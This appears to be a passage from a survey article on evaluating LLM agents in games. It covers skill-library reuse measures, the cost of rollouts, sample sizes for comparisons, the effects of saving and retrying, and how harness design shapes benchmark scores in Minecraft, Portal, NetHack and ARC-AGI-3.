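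Failed reuse also postpones the break-even point. If the skill fails a quarter of the time and the agent must then solve the subgoal afresh, the average saving falls from 28 steps to 18, and the entry breaks even at the fourth reuse. Unused entries postpone it further. If the agent reuses only one entry in five, the savings from that entry must cover the steps spent building all five, which takes eleven reuses even at the full saving of 28 steps. This ratio is realistic, since the final programs in *SEAR* imported only 16% to 21% of the available skill modules.

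*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) measured a break-even point for skill reuse in Minecraft. Its agent represents each skill as a finite automaton, a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to the next. Learning an automaton takes many queries to a language model, but adapting it takes few, for example when replacing stone with iron in a mining skill. The paper compares this agent with Voyager, an earlier agent that stores skills as programs. The table gives the total number of queries each agent had used by each milestone on the way to a diamond.

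| Milestone | Queries by Voyager | Queries by CEDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4 | 18 |
| Crafting table | 13 | 20 |
| Cobblestone | 25 | 23 |
| Furnace | 34 | 28 |
| Iron | 41 | 30 |
| Diamond | 75 | 37 |

CEDAR starts 14 queries behind and moves ahead at the third milestone. Both agents reuse skills, so the comparison shows the benefit of entries that take more queries to build rather than the value of reuse itself. In a more direct example from *SEAR*, Kimi K3's library lowered its success by 26 points over the first seven steps of a task sequence but raised it by 24 to 35 points from step 28 onward.

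### Five ways to measure reuse

Zhang separates five levels at which a skill can affect an agent: exposure (the agent sees the skill's name in a list), retrieval (a search ranks it highly), activation (the harness loads its text), use (the agent follows it) and outcome (the result improves). A high count at one level is weak evidence about the next. These are the common measures, with the main ways each can mislead.

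| Measure | What the experimenter does | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval count | Counts how often the agent fetches stored skills | The agent may ignore the skill or not need it |
| Concentration | Calculates how unevenly uses are spread over skills | Skills used once each look the same as skills used 100 times each |
| Removing the bank | Runs the same agent with and without its skills | The bank also adds text and computation, and a trained player may depend on it |
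| Swapping banks | Gives the agent skills that another agent collected | The bank may give away answers, or its format may not suit the new agent |
| New world | Moves the agent and its bank to an unseen seed | The model may already know the solution from pretraining |

The amount of reuse a paper reports depends on how it counts retrievals. *Skill-Pro* (2026) defines its in-domain reuse rate as the fraction of stored entries that the agent used at least once. An agent can score 100% on this measure by storing three skills and using each once. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which an entry has $N$ reuses only if it appears in $N + 1$ solutions.

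*LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that frequent reuse may not mean the reused content helps much. In this system, a manager model splits software tasks among specialized agents and keeps the successful ones in a library. Across 50 tasks, 79% to 86% of the manager's calls went to agents already in the library, depending on the model. In a separate ablation with another model, the system solved 30 of 50 tasks in full, 24 without the library, and 28 when the researchers shuffled the content that reused agents supplied. If that content were the main source of the library's benefit, shuffling it should have done nearly as much damage as removing the library. The sample is too small to settle the question, because each success rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

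Comparing episodes in which the agent retrieved a skill with episodes in which it didn't is also misleading. A player has to survive long enough to need an iron skill, so episodes with iron skills will look better even if the skills are useless. Pairing each task with a run that has no skill bank doesn't fully solve this. Zhang gives an example in which every run has a 50% chance of success and the skills have no effect, but the agent happens to retrieve a skill only in runs that succeed. Those runs all succeed, while independent runs of the same tasks without skills succeed half the time, so the skills appear to add 50 percentage points. Comparing all runs with the bank against all runs without it gives the correct answer of zero.

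The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient. If $x_i$ is the number of times the agent used skill $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average over $n$ skills, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The Gini coefficient $G$ of skill use is 0 when four skills have ten uses each, and 0.675 when one skill has 37 uses and the others have one each. Wu and colleagues report values from 0.50 in Candy Crush to 0.72 in 2048 for COS-PLAY. A high value can mean that the agent found one very useful skill, that one subgoal recurs more often than the rest, or that the bank contains a vague entry that matches everything. Splitting one popular skill into several narrower ones also changes the value without changing how the agent plays. The coefficient is therefore useful for describing a bank but provides little evidence of whether the bank helps.

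Removing the bank tests that directly, but it also shortens the prompt and frees up computation. A better control would replace the skills with irrelevant text of the same length. The experimenter should also run each condition many times. If an agent succeeds half the time with or without its bank, and plays each task once per condition, it will succeed without the bank and fail with it on about a quarter of the tasks by chance. Someone reading those failures could easily invent reasons why the skills caused them.

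### Voyager and its skill library

Voyager made skill libraries popular among people who build LLM agents. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs, with no updates to its weights. The agent worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's inventory and surroundings.
2. The harness searches the library for the five most relevant programs and adds them to the prompt.
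3. GPT-4 writes a program, which can call the stored ones, and the game runs it.
4. The harness returns error messages and feedback such as a list of missing materials, and GPT-4 revises the program.
5. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the player completed the task. If so, the program enters the library. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the library by removing it. Over three runs, the agent needed about as many rounds of prompting to reach wooden tools with the library (6) as without it (7), and slightly more to reach stone tools (11 against 9). It reached iron tools sooner with the library, in 21 rounds rather than 29. One of three runs reached diamond tools with the library, and none did without it. This pattern fits the dependency graph, since the agent has more chances to call earlier programs when making later tools,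 but three runs are too few to establish the pattern.

Voyager also attempted four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, in a new world with an empty inventory. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 of 12 without it, so success in a new world shows little about reuse here. The library mainly saved time, reducing the average from 26 to 36 rounds per task to 18 to 21. These figures exclude the rounds spent building the library. If that took a full exploration run of 160 rounds, the average saving of about 11 rounds per task would make up for it after 15 such tasks, although the exploration also had other value.

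AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four after researchers gave it Voyager's library. The stored programs were therefore useful to a different agent, but this doesn't show whether AutoGPT reused general procedures or copied solutions to closely related tasks.

Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi later repeated the ablation with 25 trials per task, which gives much stronger evidence. The averages in this table cover only successful trials.

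| Task | Rounds without library (successes) | Rounds with library (successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 6.9 (25 of 25) | 4.2 (25 of 25) |
| Iron pickaxe | 30.4 (25 of 25) | 16.2 (25 of 25) |
| Diamond pickaxe | 33.4 (11 of 25) | 28.9 (17 of 25) |
| Lava bucket | 26.4 (19 of 25) | 22.3 (25 of 25) |
| Compass | 25.9 (17 of 25) | 17.7 (25 of 25) |

The iron pickaxe gives the cleanest comparison of speed because every trial succeeded, so the averages cover all the runs. The library nearly halved the number of rounds. Chen and his co-authors compared Voyager with their own agent on the same map and from the same starting point, which makes that comparison fair but doesn't test how well either agent's skills work on new terrain.

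### Libraries that agents rarely reused

Outside games, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2024) examined skill libraries in two systems for mathematics and found surprisingly little reuse. One of them, LEGO-Prover, turns written proofs into formal ones that the proof checker Isabelle can verify, and stores lemmas (small proved statements) for later problems. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its final, successful attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

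The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer maths questions and stores helper functions. Over 3,201 questions, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted three successful reuses. Two were of a function that checks for prime numbers, and one was of a function that checks for perfect squares.

Both systems had nevertheless beaten their original baselines. To find out why, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues removed the opportunity for reuse but kept as much of the rest as possible. When they gave each problem its own library, LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer on a sample of 12. TroVE normally generates 15 programs per question, some with the library and some without, and picks the most common answer. When they disabled the library but still generated 15 programs per question, TroVE's accuracy on number problems rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The systems' original gains over their baselines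 probably came from repeated attempts and error correction.

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested whether the model in LEGO-Prover learns from old lemmas without copying them. They measured how much of a lemma's text would have to change for it to appear in a solution. Retrieved lemmas resembled individual solutions more closely than unretrieved ones did, so the model did make some use of them. But retrieved lemmas were no more likely than unretrieved ones to resemble two different solutions, so they seemed too specific to help with a second problem.

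The 2025 paper also compared costs. With 50 attempts per problem on a fifth of the test problems, GPT-4o solved 29.3% using LEGO-Prover and 23.1% using a simpler method without a library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, and its advantage almost disappeared. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about TroVE. Plain sampling had scored 12% in the original comparison, but it scored 24% with 15 samples per question, slightly more than TroVE's 22%.

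These results show that a higher score is poor evidence of reuse, but language models may still be able to reuse skills. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the datasets may have offered few opportunities for reuse. Competition problems are diverse, and standard Python libraries already cover much of what they share, so the subgoals may not have recurred. A crafting game avoids this problem, because an agent that collects wood in every episode has an obvious chance to reuse the skill.

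On the objection about extra computation, Zhang points out that comparisons with and without equal budgets answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to switch on an existing skill bank may reasonably treat the extra computation as part of using it. But a claim that the agent learned reusable skills requires evidence that the same computation without the skills would have achieved less.

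### Useful skills and reused skills

More recent experiments give strong evidence that a good skill can help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 professional tasks, in areas from finance to cybersecurity, along with skills that people wrote independently of the benchmark. Each skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files. The average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

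Skills that the agents wrote for themselves instead lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points, compared with no skills, in the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested. Sometimes the agents never found the skills they had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skills contained mistakes stated confidently. However, the agents wrote these skills before attempting the task, so they had no experience to draw on, whereas Voyager stored a program only after it had worked.

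SkillsBench measures whether agents can use a skill, not whether they can reuse one, because each task comes with its own bundle. The agent doesn't have to build a library or choose from one that has grown over many tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that extra text in the prompt may also explain part of the gain. Length alone seems unlikely to explain most of it, because short and standard-length skills raised pass rates by 19 to 21.5 points, while the most exhaustive ones added only 0.7 points. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a more realistic test that compares no skills, a hand-picked skill and automatic selection from an installed library, with and without memory of earlier work.

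Selection matters because adding skills to a library can lower an agent's performance. Zhang describes an experiment that started with small sets of skills, each of which had raised the pass rate on its task by at least 4 points. Expanding these sets to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 points, apparently in large part because the agent chose the wrong ones. The robotics survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports mixed results for a system called ASPIRE. Its average success on a set of long tasks rose from 4.7% with an empty library to 30.5% with a full one, but its success on one task fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew. The survey concludes that reuse reduces the effort of adapting to a new task more reliably than it raises success. Voyager's results on new tasks fit this conclusion, so an experiment that records only wins could miss much of the benefit.

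Newer models reuse their own skills when the tasks allow it. Across half of a robotics curriculum in *SEAR*, Opus imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times, while the other models reused between 26 and 126 different skills. The researchers also found names from inherited notes in 83% to 93% of Opus's new programs, but in none of the matched programs written without a library. This is better evidence of use than a retrieval log because it shows that the stored material reached the agent's actions. Opus is much stronger than the models in the mathematics studies, but robot tasks also repeat the same movements more often, so we can't tell how much of the difference in reuse comes from the model.

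*SkillCraft* (2026) has a similar problem. Its hard tasks contain more repeated steps by design, so difficulty and recurrence rise together. Its agents called stored skills 2.3 to 3.0 times on easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 times on hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro's skills reduced its tool calls by 29% on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones.

An experimenter could separate them in the crafting game above by keeping the rules and the length of the dependency chain fixed and varying only how often episodes require iron. If the agent is reusing its iron skills, their benefit should grow with the number of times it needs iron. If the skill bank helps just as much when no subgoal recurs, the benefit must come from something else, such as the extra text or computation.

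## Cheap rollouts: what a repeated game costs and what it buys

An experiment that varies how often the agent needs iron takes many episodes, because luck alone can make one game go well and the next go badly. Researchers like games partly because they are cheap to repeat, but the price depends heavily on the model that plays. The cost of an episode is roughly

$$C = N c_{\text{game}} + M c_{\text{model}}.$$

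The game advances $N$ steps, each costing $c_{\text{game}}$, and the harness calls the model $M$ times, each call costing $c_{\text{model}}$.

### Simulating the game and running the model

Cornelisse's Craftax agent has only 14 million parameters and needs very little computation to choose an action, so the speed of the game largely determines how much training is practical. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed Craftax for this reason. They rewrote an older survival game, Crafter, as Craftax-Classic and trained an agent on it for 1 billion steps in under an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). Craftax-Classic runs up to 250 times faster than Crafter, so an hour of play in the new version could have taken more than ten days in the original.

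If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, a billion steps of Craftax-Classic cost at most $2, including training. At that rate, Cornelisse's 20 billion steps would have cost about $40. Her bill was probably higher, because the full version of Craftax is more complex.

Other simulators are faster still. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes 12 environments that each run at a million steps per second. The PufferLib project reports that its next version trains at up to 4 million steps per second on a single consumer GPU, and demonstrates an agent learning the Atari game Breakout from scratch in 30 seconds.

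This speed helps little when a large language model chooses the actions. In September 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, a 3D puzzle game. The harness paused the game while it waited for the model, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The full recordings last about 24 hours, but only about two hours without the pauses, so even an infinitely fast version of Portal would have shortened the run by less than a tenth. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues ran two open-source agents by other developers in Slay the Spire 2, waiting for the model took up 96% of the playing time.

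Minecraft is a partial exception because walking and mining take real time. In the Gemini team's run, each player had a program running about 40% of the time. A faster game server could have shortened the run considerably, but it would not have reduced the number or cost of model calls.

Wu and colleagues' system, COS-PLAY, lies between these extremes. They trained its 8-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs. They paid no fee per call for the model's own moves, but it still had to generate text for each one. Training used far fewer episodes than Craftax agents need.

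| Game | Training rounds | Episodes per round | Total episodes | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 7 | 8 | 56 | 200 placements |
| 2048 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 200 moves |
| Candy Crush | 10 | 8 | 80 | 50 swaps |
| Super Mario Bros. | 20 | 8 | 160 | 200 actions |
| Avalon | 20 | 20 | 400 | 5 quests |
| Diplomacy | 25 | 28 | 700 | 20 phases |

The 80 episodes of 2048 contain at most 16,000 moves. Craftax-Classic runs that many steps in less than a tenth of a second, and Cornelisse's agent took over a million times as many. COS-PLAY needed so little play because it started from a pretrained language model, which Wu and colleagues had also trained on 60 games per environment played by GPT-5.4. The episode counts include neither those games nor the cost of opponents. In Avalon and Diplomacy, COS-PLAY trained against copies of GPT-5-mini, so every episode also required calls to a commercial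 model.

### What a run by a frontier model costs

The Portal run made 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's API prices. CozyBlaze paid much less because a $200 subscription covered the usage. The API cost is a better basis for budgeting other experiments, since a subscription limits how often anyone can repeat such a run.

Reports put the cost of the Minecraft run at either $520 or $1,040. Both figures come from Faldor and colleagues, who used the introductory list price of Gemini 4 Argon for the lower one and the standard price for the higher one. Both cover the four players up to the moment they won. The whole session, including a day of activity after the win and a fifth agent that observed the game, came to about $810 or $1,620. These are estimates from list prices and token counts, and they don't show what Google spent to run the model. The bill would have been higher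 without caching, which lets a provider reuse its work on text it has already processed. The cache supplied 91% of the players' 1.35 billion input tokens.

For comparison, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts outside games, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800.

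| What the money buys | Price | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One playthrough of Portal | $571 | 17 cents per tool call |
| One Minecraft win, introductory price | $520 | 2.2 cents per model call |
| One Minecraft win, standard price | $1,040 | 4.3 cents per model call |
| 21,730 rollouts outside games | about $40,000 | $1.84 per rollout |
| One agent on eight benchmarks outside games | about $800 | $100 per benchmark |

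A long game can cost hundreds of times as much to run as a typical agent task because it takes so many more model calls. An office task that needed 24,000 calls would be just as expensive. Games save money in other ways, since nobody has to build a realistic company for the agent to work in or clean up after it. Nobody has to pay an expert to grade the result either, because the game can record it, as the server log did with the win in Minecraft.

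Turning reasoning off can make a run more expensive. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of short, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning effort and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning off, using the same harness. The higher cost is probably because a model that reasons less before each move needs more moves. Anyone who wants a human baseline must also pay players, though this expense was modest here. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses.

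The harness also affects how many tokens a game uses. Suppose each turn adds 200 tokens to the history and the harness resends all of it with every call. Over 1,000 turns, the model reads $200 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 1{,}000)$, or about 100 million tokens. It would read 5 million if each turn used a fresh prompt of 5,000 tokens. The two open-source agents that Cheng and colleagues ran resend their history, and in the worst game the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. Cheng and colleagues estimate that these agents used 66 to 90 times as many uncached tokens per point of score as their own agent, which gets a short new prompt for each decision. Part of that gap arises because the open-source agents played badly, which raises the number of tokens per point, and because they called the model for every action, while one call by Cheng and colleagues' agent could cover several.

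### Where rollouts are cheap

Rollouts cost almost nothing for small networks in fast simulators. A single model call in the Minecraft run cost 2.2 cents on average, as much as ten million steps of Craftax-Classic. If each of Cornelisse's 20 billion steps had needed such a call, her experiment would have cost over $430 million. Research that depends on billions of steps is therefore unaffordable with LLM agents, however fast the game runs.

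Short text games are affordable even with a frontier model. At the Portal average of 17 cents per call, a 50-move game of Candy Crush would cost about $8.60 and a hundred games about $860. The actual cost would probably be lower because the Candy Crush prompt contains only a small board and a list of legal swaps. An open model of COS-PLAY's size can play hundreds of short episodes on a single GPU cluster, enough to revise a skill bank many times.

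Portal or Minecraft can take a frontier model a full day, so most groups could pay for one run but few could pay for fifty. Single runs show that a model can finish the game, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so or which part of the harness made the difference.

### How many games a comparison needs

Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly the required number of games grows. They ran their agent at the lowest difficulty of Slay the Spire 2 under five conditions, with ten games each:

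| Condition | Wins out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt, no stored knowledge | 3 |
| Full prompt, no stored knowledge | 4 |
| Full prompt and skills written by people | 6 |
| Full prompt and skills filled in from templates | 6 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people and summaries of past games | 6 |

The rise from four wins to six is a cleaner test of the skills than the headline comparison of three wins against six, which also changes the prompt.

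The $p \approx 0.37$ for the headline comparison comes from Fisher's exact test. If the skills made no difference, the 9 wins could have fallen on any 9 of the 20 games with equal probability. Of the 167,960 ways to place them, 62,120, or 37%, leave the two conditions at least three wins apart.

The skills may still help despite this result, because ten games could easily miss a large effect. Even if the skills doubled the agent's true win rate from 30% to 60%, an experiment with ten games per condition would reach $p < 0.05$ only about one time in eight. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, running from 11% to 60% for three wins in ten and from 31% to 83% for six.

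A standard formula gives the number of games needed per condition:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true win rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The constant 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For win rates of 30% and 60%, the formula gives 42 games per condition. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and requires about 49. By the same formula, distinguishing 40% from 60%, the cleaner comparison, takes 97 games per condition, and distinguishing 30% from 40% takes 356.

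Cheng and colleagues' games lasted a median of about 80 minutes, so 84 games would take around 112 hours if run one after another. That is manageable, especially since games can run in parallel. Kapoor and Stroebl cut their evaluations from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. But running games in parallel doesn't save money. Eighty-four Minecraft runs would cost about $44,000 at the introductory price, more than the total cost of all 21,730 rollouts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

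According to Cheng and colleagues, recent game experiments with LLM agents typically use 3 to 25 episodes per condition, which is enough to detect only very large effects. Cheng and colleagues combined similar conditions to get more data, as experimenters sometimes do. The agent won 18 of 30 games with skills and 7 of 20 without, which lowers $p$ to about 0.148. However, the combined comparison answers a less specific question, because each group mixes different prompts and different kinds of stored knowledge.

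A finer score can also help, because a win or a loss gives very little information about a game that lasted 80 minutes. *AlphaDefect* (2026), a later paper on Slay the Spire 2, cites an experiment that scored a system called DemoEvolve by the average floor its agent reached. That average rose from 18.17 to 28.83 on seeds held back for testing. But an agent that climbs higher doesn't necessarily win more often, so an experimenter should choose the measure before seeing the results.

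Even fine-grained scores can be noisy. Wu and colleagues measured an average score of 458 for GPT-5.4 over 16 games of Tetris, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 204. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of games, so reaching plus or minus 50 would take about 270 games.

The extra games should also cover different seeds. Playing 42 seeds once each gives a better estimate of the overall win rate than playing one seed 42 times, but with only one game per seed, an experimenter can't tell whether a loss came from a hard map or an unlucky choice by the model. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, addresses this problem by giving each agent five attempts at each of 89 tasks. An experimenter can also use the same seeds in both conditions being compared, so that easy maps don't favour one of them.

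Repetition matters for learning as well as for measurement, because an agent can only learn from events it has seen. An agent with an untrained network entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of Cornelisse's 1,000 episodes. At that rate, it would have a 73% chance of never entering the dungeon in 80 episodes, and would need about 750 episodes for a 95% chance of entering at least once. An LLM agent needs fewer episodes if it already knows that the dungeon exists and looks for it.

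### Saving a game and trying again

Restoring a saved game lets an experimenter repeat only the part being tested. To test a skill for beating a boss, for example, the experimenter can save just before the fight and play it fifty times with the skill and fifty times without, rather than replaying the hour of play before it each time. The result applies only to the saved situation, so a good experiment would use saves from many different games.

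The save must include the agent's state as well as the complete state of the game. If the harness restores the game but not the agent's notes, those notes may already describe how the boss will attack.

Saving also makes a hard game much easier to win. Suppose a game has 20 dangerous passages and a player survives each with probability 0.8. The chance of surviving all 20 in one game is $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$, so the player would need about 87 full games on average to win once. If the same player could save before each passage, they would need an average of 1.25 attempts per passage, or 25 in total.

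Antithesis, a company that sells software-testing tools, applied this idea to NetHack in November 2026. Its tools run programs inside a deterministic hypervisor, which simulates a whole computer so that the same inputs always produce the same results. A search can return to any earlier point in the game, try different actions from there and keep the branches that look promising. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) used this method to find a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, with a median time of under two minutes on the seeds where the search succeeded. They describe a system in which a person or an AI agent partly specifies how to play and the search fills in the rest.

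GPT-6 Astra's victory in September differed from a win found by search because the model could not go back after a mistake. According to Kenny, it played on a public server as a dwarven Valkyrie, a character that suits beginners. In NetHack the character's death ends the game, so the model had to judge each risk before knowing the outcome. A search can let the character die, restore the game and try another action. It produces a sequence of inputs that wins on one seed but would almost certainly fail on another, because the dungeon would be different.

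Each approach measures something the other can't. The search shows that most seeds are winnable and that a computer can find a winning path quickly, which is useful for testing software. Ryan and his co-authors point out that earlier wins by bots and AI models depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters, while their own method works with any character. But their success rate doesn't estimate how often the system would win a game it could play only once. The five-minute figure measures elapsed time, not how much computation the search used or how many failed branches it explored.

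Retries can mislead even when nobody restores a save. If an agent wins each game independently with probability $p$, its chance of winning at least once in $k$ games is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An agent that wins 10% of its games has a 65% chance of winning at least once in ten attempts. An agent that wins 30% has nearly the same chance in three attempts. Readers can't distinguish the two agents if they are told only that each one beat the game.

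Kenny avoids this problem by stating that the model won on its third attempt and publishing all three runs. Even so, one win in three games is compatible with a true win rate from about 6% to 79%. Stopping at the first win also tends to overstate the win rate.

An evaluation should state how many attempts the agent had, whether it could restore saved games and which games the experimenters excluded. Cheng and colleagues used the first ten completed games in each condition, so they could not pick the best ten afterwards. In their comparison with the two open-source agents, they reran games that the harness had interrupted instead of counting them as losses. Rerunning them is reasonable, but it can bias a result if long games are interrupted more often, because long games are also more likely to end in a win. During the Gemini run, the Minecraft server saved the world every five minutes and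 restarted six times. Those saves protected against technical failures, but players who died still returned under the game's normal rules.

Evaluators should also report what the agent kept between attempts. Three attempts are three samples of the same ability if the agent starts each game with no record of the last one. But if it keeps notes, it knows more by the third attempt, and averaging the three scores would hide any improvement.

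## The interface: is the model or the harness being tested?

The harness determines what the agent sees, what counts as an action, whether the game waits while the model thinks, and whether the agent keeps its notes between attempts. Any of these design choices can make a game easier, sometimes by removing the difficulty that led researchers to choose it. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and researchers need extra experiments to find out how much each contributed.

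### What a harness can take over

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a fairly generous harness for Pokémon Red, an adventure game for the Game Boy. On each turn, the agent receives a screenshot with a coordinate grid over it, a text readout of the game's state and a map of the tiles its character can walk on. It can press several buttons per turn and keep a notes file across sessions. A human player gets only the picture and has to work out which parts are doorways and which are walls. The map shows the agent where it can walk, so the agent mostly has to decide where to go.

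Some harnesses don't give the model images of the game. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that GPT-6 Astra cleared the orc starting zone in 40 minutes without dying, using network data from the server and files of quest information. This is some evidence of Astra's ability to follow quests, but it doesn't test its ability to interpret images.

A text interface can also reveal things that no human player could see. Mineflayer, a programming library for Minecraft bots, reports the exact blocks around the player, including those behind solid rock. An agent can therefore find nearby iron with a query, while a person would have to dig for it.

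Larger actions reduce the number of decisions the model has to make in a game. Faldor and colleagues report that the median program in the Gemini team's Minecraft run lasted 33.5 seconds. An agent at a keyboard acting five times a second would need about 170 actions to cover the same time. A pathfinding plugin also steers the player around obstacles while a program runs.

A list of legal moves helps an agent more in some games than in others. An 8 × 8 Candy Crush board has 112 pairs of neighbouring candies, and under the usual rules a swap is legal only if it makes a match. A harness that lists the legal swaps has already found every match, so an agent choosing from the list at random would score on every move. Such a list would help much less in Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner is legal even when it makes the puzzle unsolvable.

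Pausing the game removes time pressure, as it did in Astra's Portal run. The technology site tbreak reports that the harness also supplied player coordinates with the screenshots. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* (2026) put Astra "in a league of its own" for spatial reasoning in a physics-driven world. The run shows that Astra can solve Portal's puzzles, but it provides little evidence that the model could judge its own position from the screenshots alone or time a jump in a moving game.

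Retries matter most where death is permanent, as in NetHack, which Ryan and colleagues beat by reloading.

Memory is harder to classify as help because models differ in how well they use it. This makes it difficult to say how much a harness helps without naming the model. The blogger qingze recounts an example from Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 played Pokémon with a folder for its own notes. The model treated the folder as a transcript and accumulated 31 files.

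### ARC-AGI-3 with two kinds of memory

The clearest measurement of a harness's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of short, unfamiliar games without instructions. The games are turn-based and deterministic. According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, a player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal and plan a route to it. The benchmark also counts the actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

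The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra's best score was either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort:

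| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off and the adapted harness than with maximum reasoning and the standard one. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapted harness's gain at that setting probably comes from keeping more of the conversation.

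Which score better reflects the abilities ARC-AGI-3 was built to test depends on whether those abilities include note-taking. Exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning do not obviously include deciding what to write down before other information is lost. If note-taking is a separate ability, the standard harness adds a test of it, and Astra's lower score comes largely from that added test. ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with it. Writing good notes is probably also part of doing long work well, as it is for people who hand over a job at the end of every shift.

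The gap was still there in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% puts Astra ahead, but Fable leads when both models use the standard setup.

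That mistake is easy to make. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September model, put the 99.9% score in its opening summary and said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) pointed out the same day that the rival Fable 5 had no published result.

### Two long attempts at Minecraft

In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI let GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours through ordinary computer control. Astra got further than any other AI system in the test but did not finish the game. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra had put its most valuable items in a chest, and a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed both the chest and Astra's bed. Players return to their bed after dying, so Astra lost its base as well as its equipment, and it then spent several hours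 farming potatoes.

A month later, Google DeepMind published the Gemini team's 27-hour win. That run differs from GPT-6 Astra's in at least three ways that could explain the result, so the win isn't clear evidence that Gemini 4 Argon is much better at Minecraft.

The Gemini agents played by writing 2,783 short JavaScript programs, which Mineflayer ran, and reading the text that came back. They never looked at a screen or pressed a key. To find the underground stronghold that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender, items that fly towards the nearest stronghold. Its program recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two paths crossed, which was 43 metres from the portal room. The agents also read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, which a human player has to guess from its movements. Faldor and colleagues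 acknowledge that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

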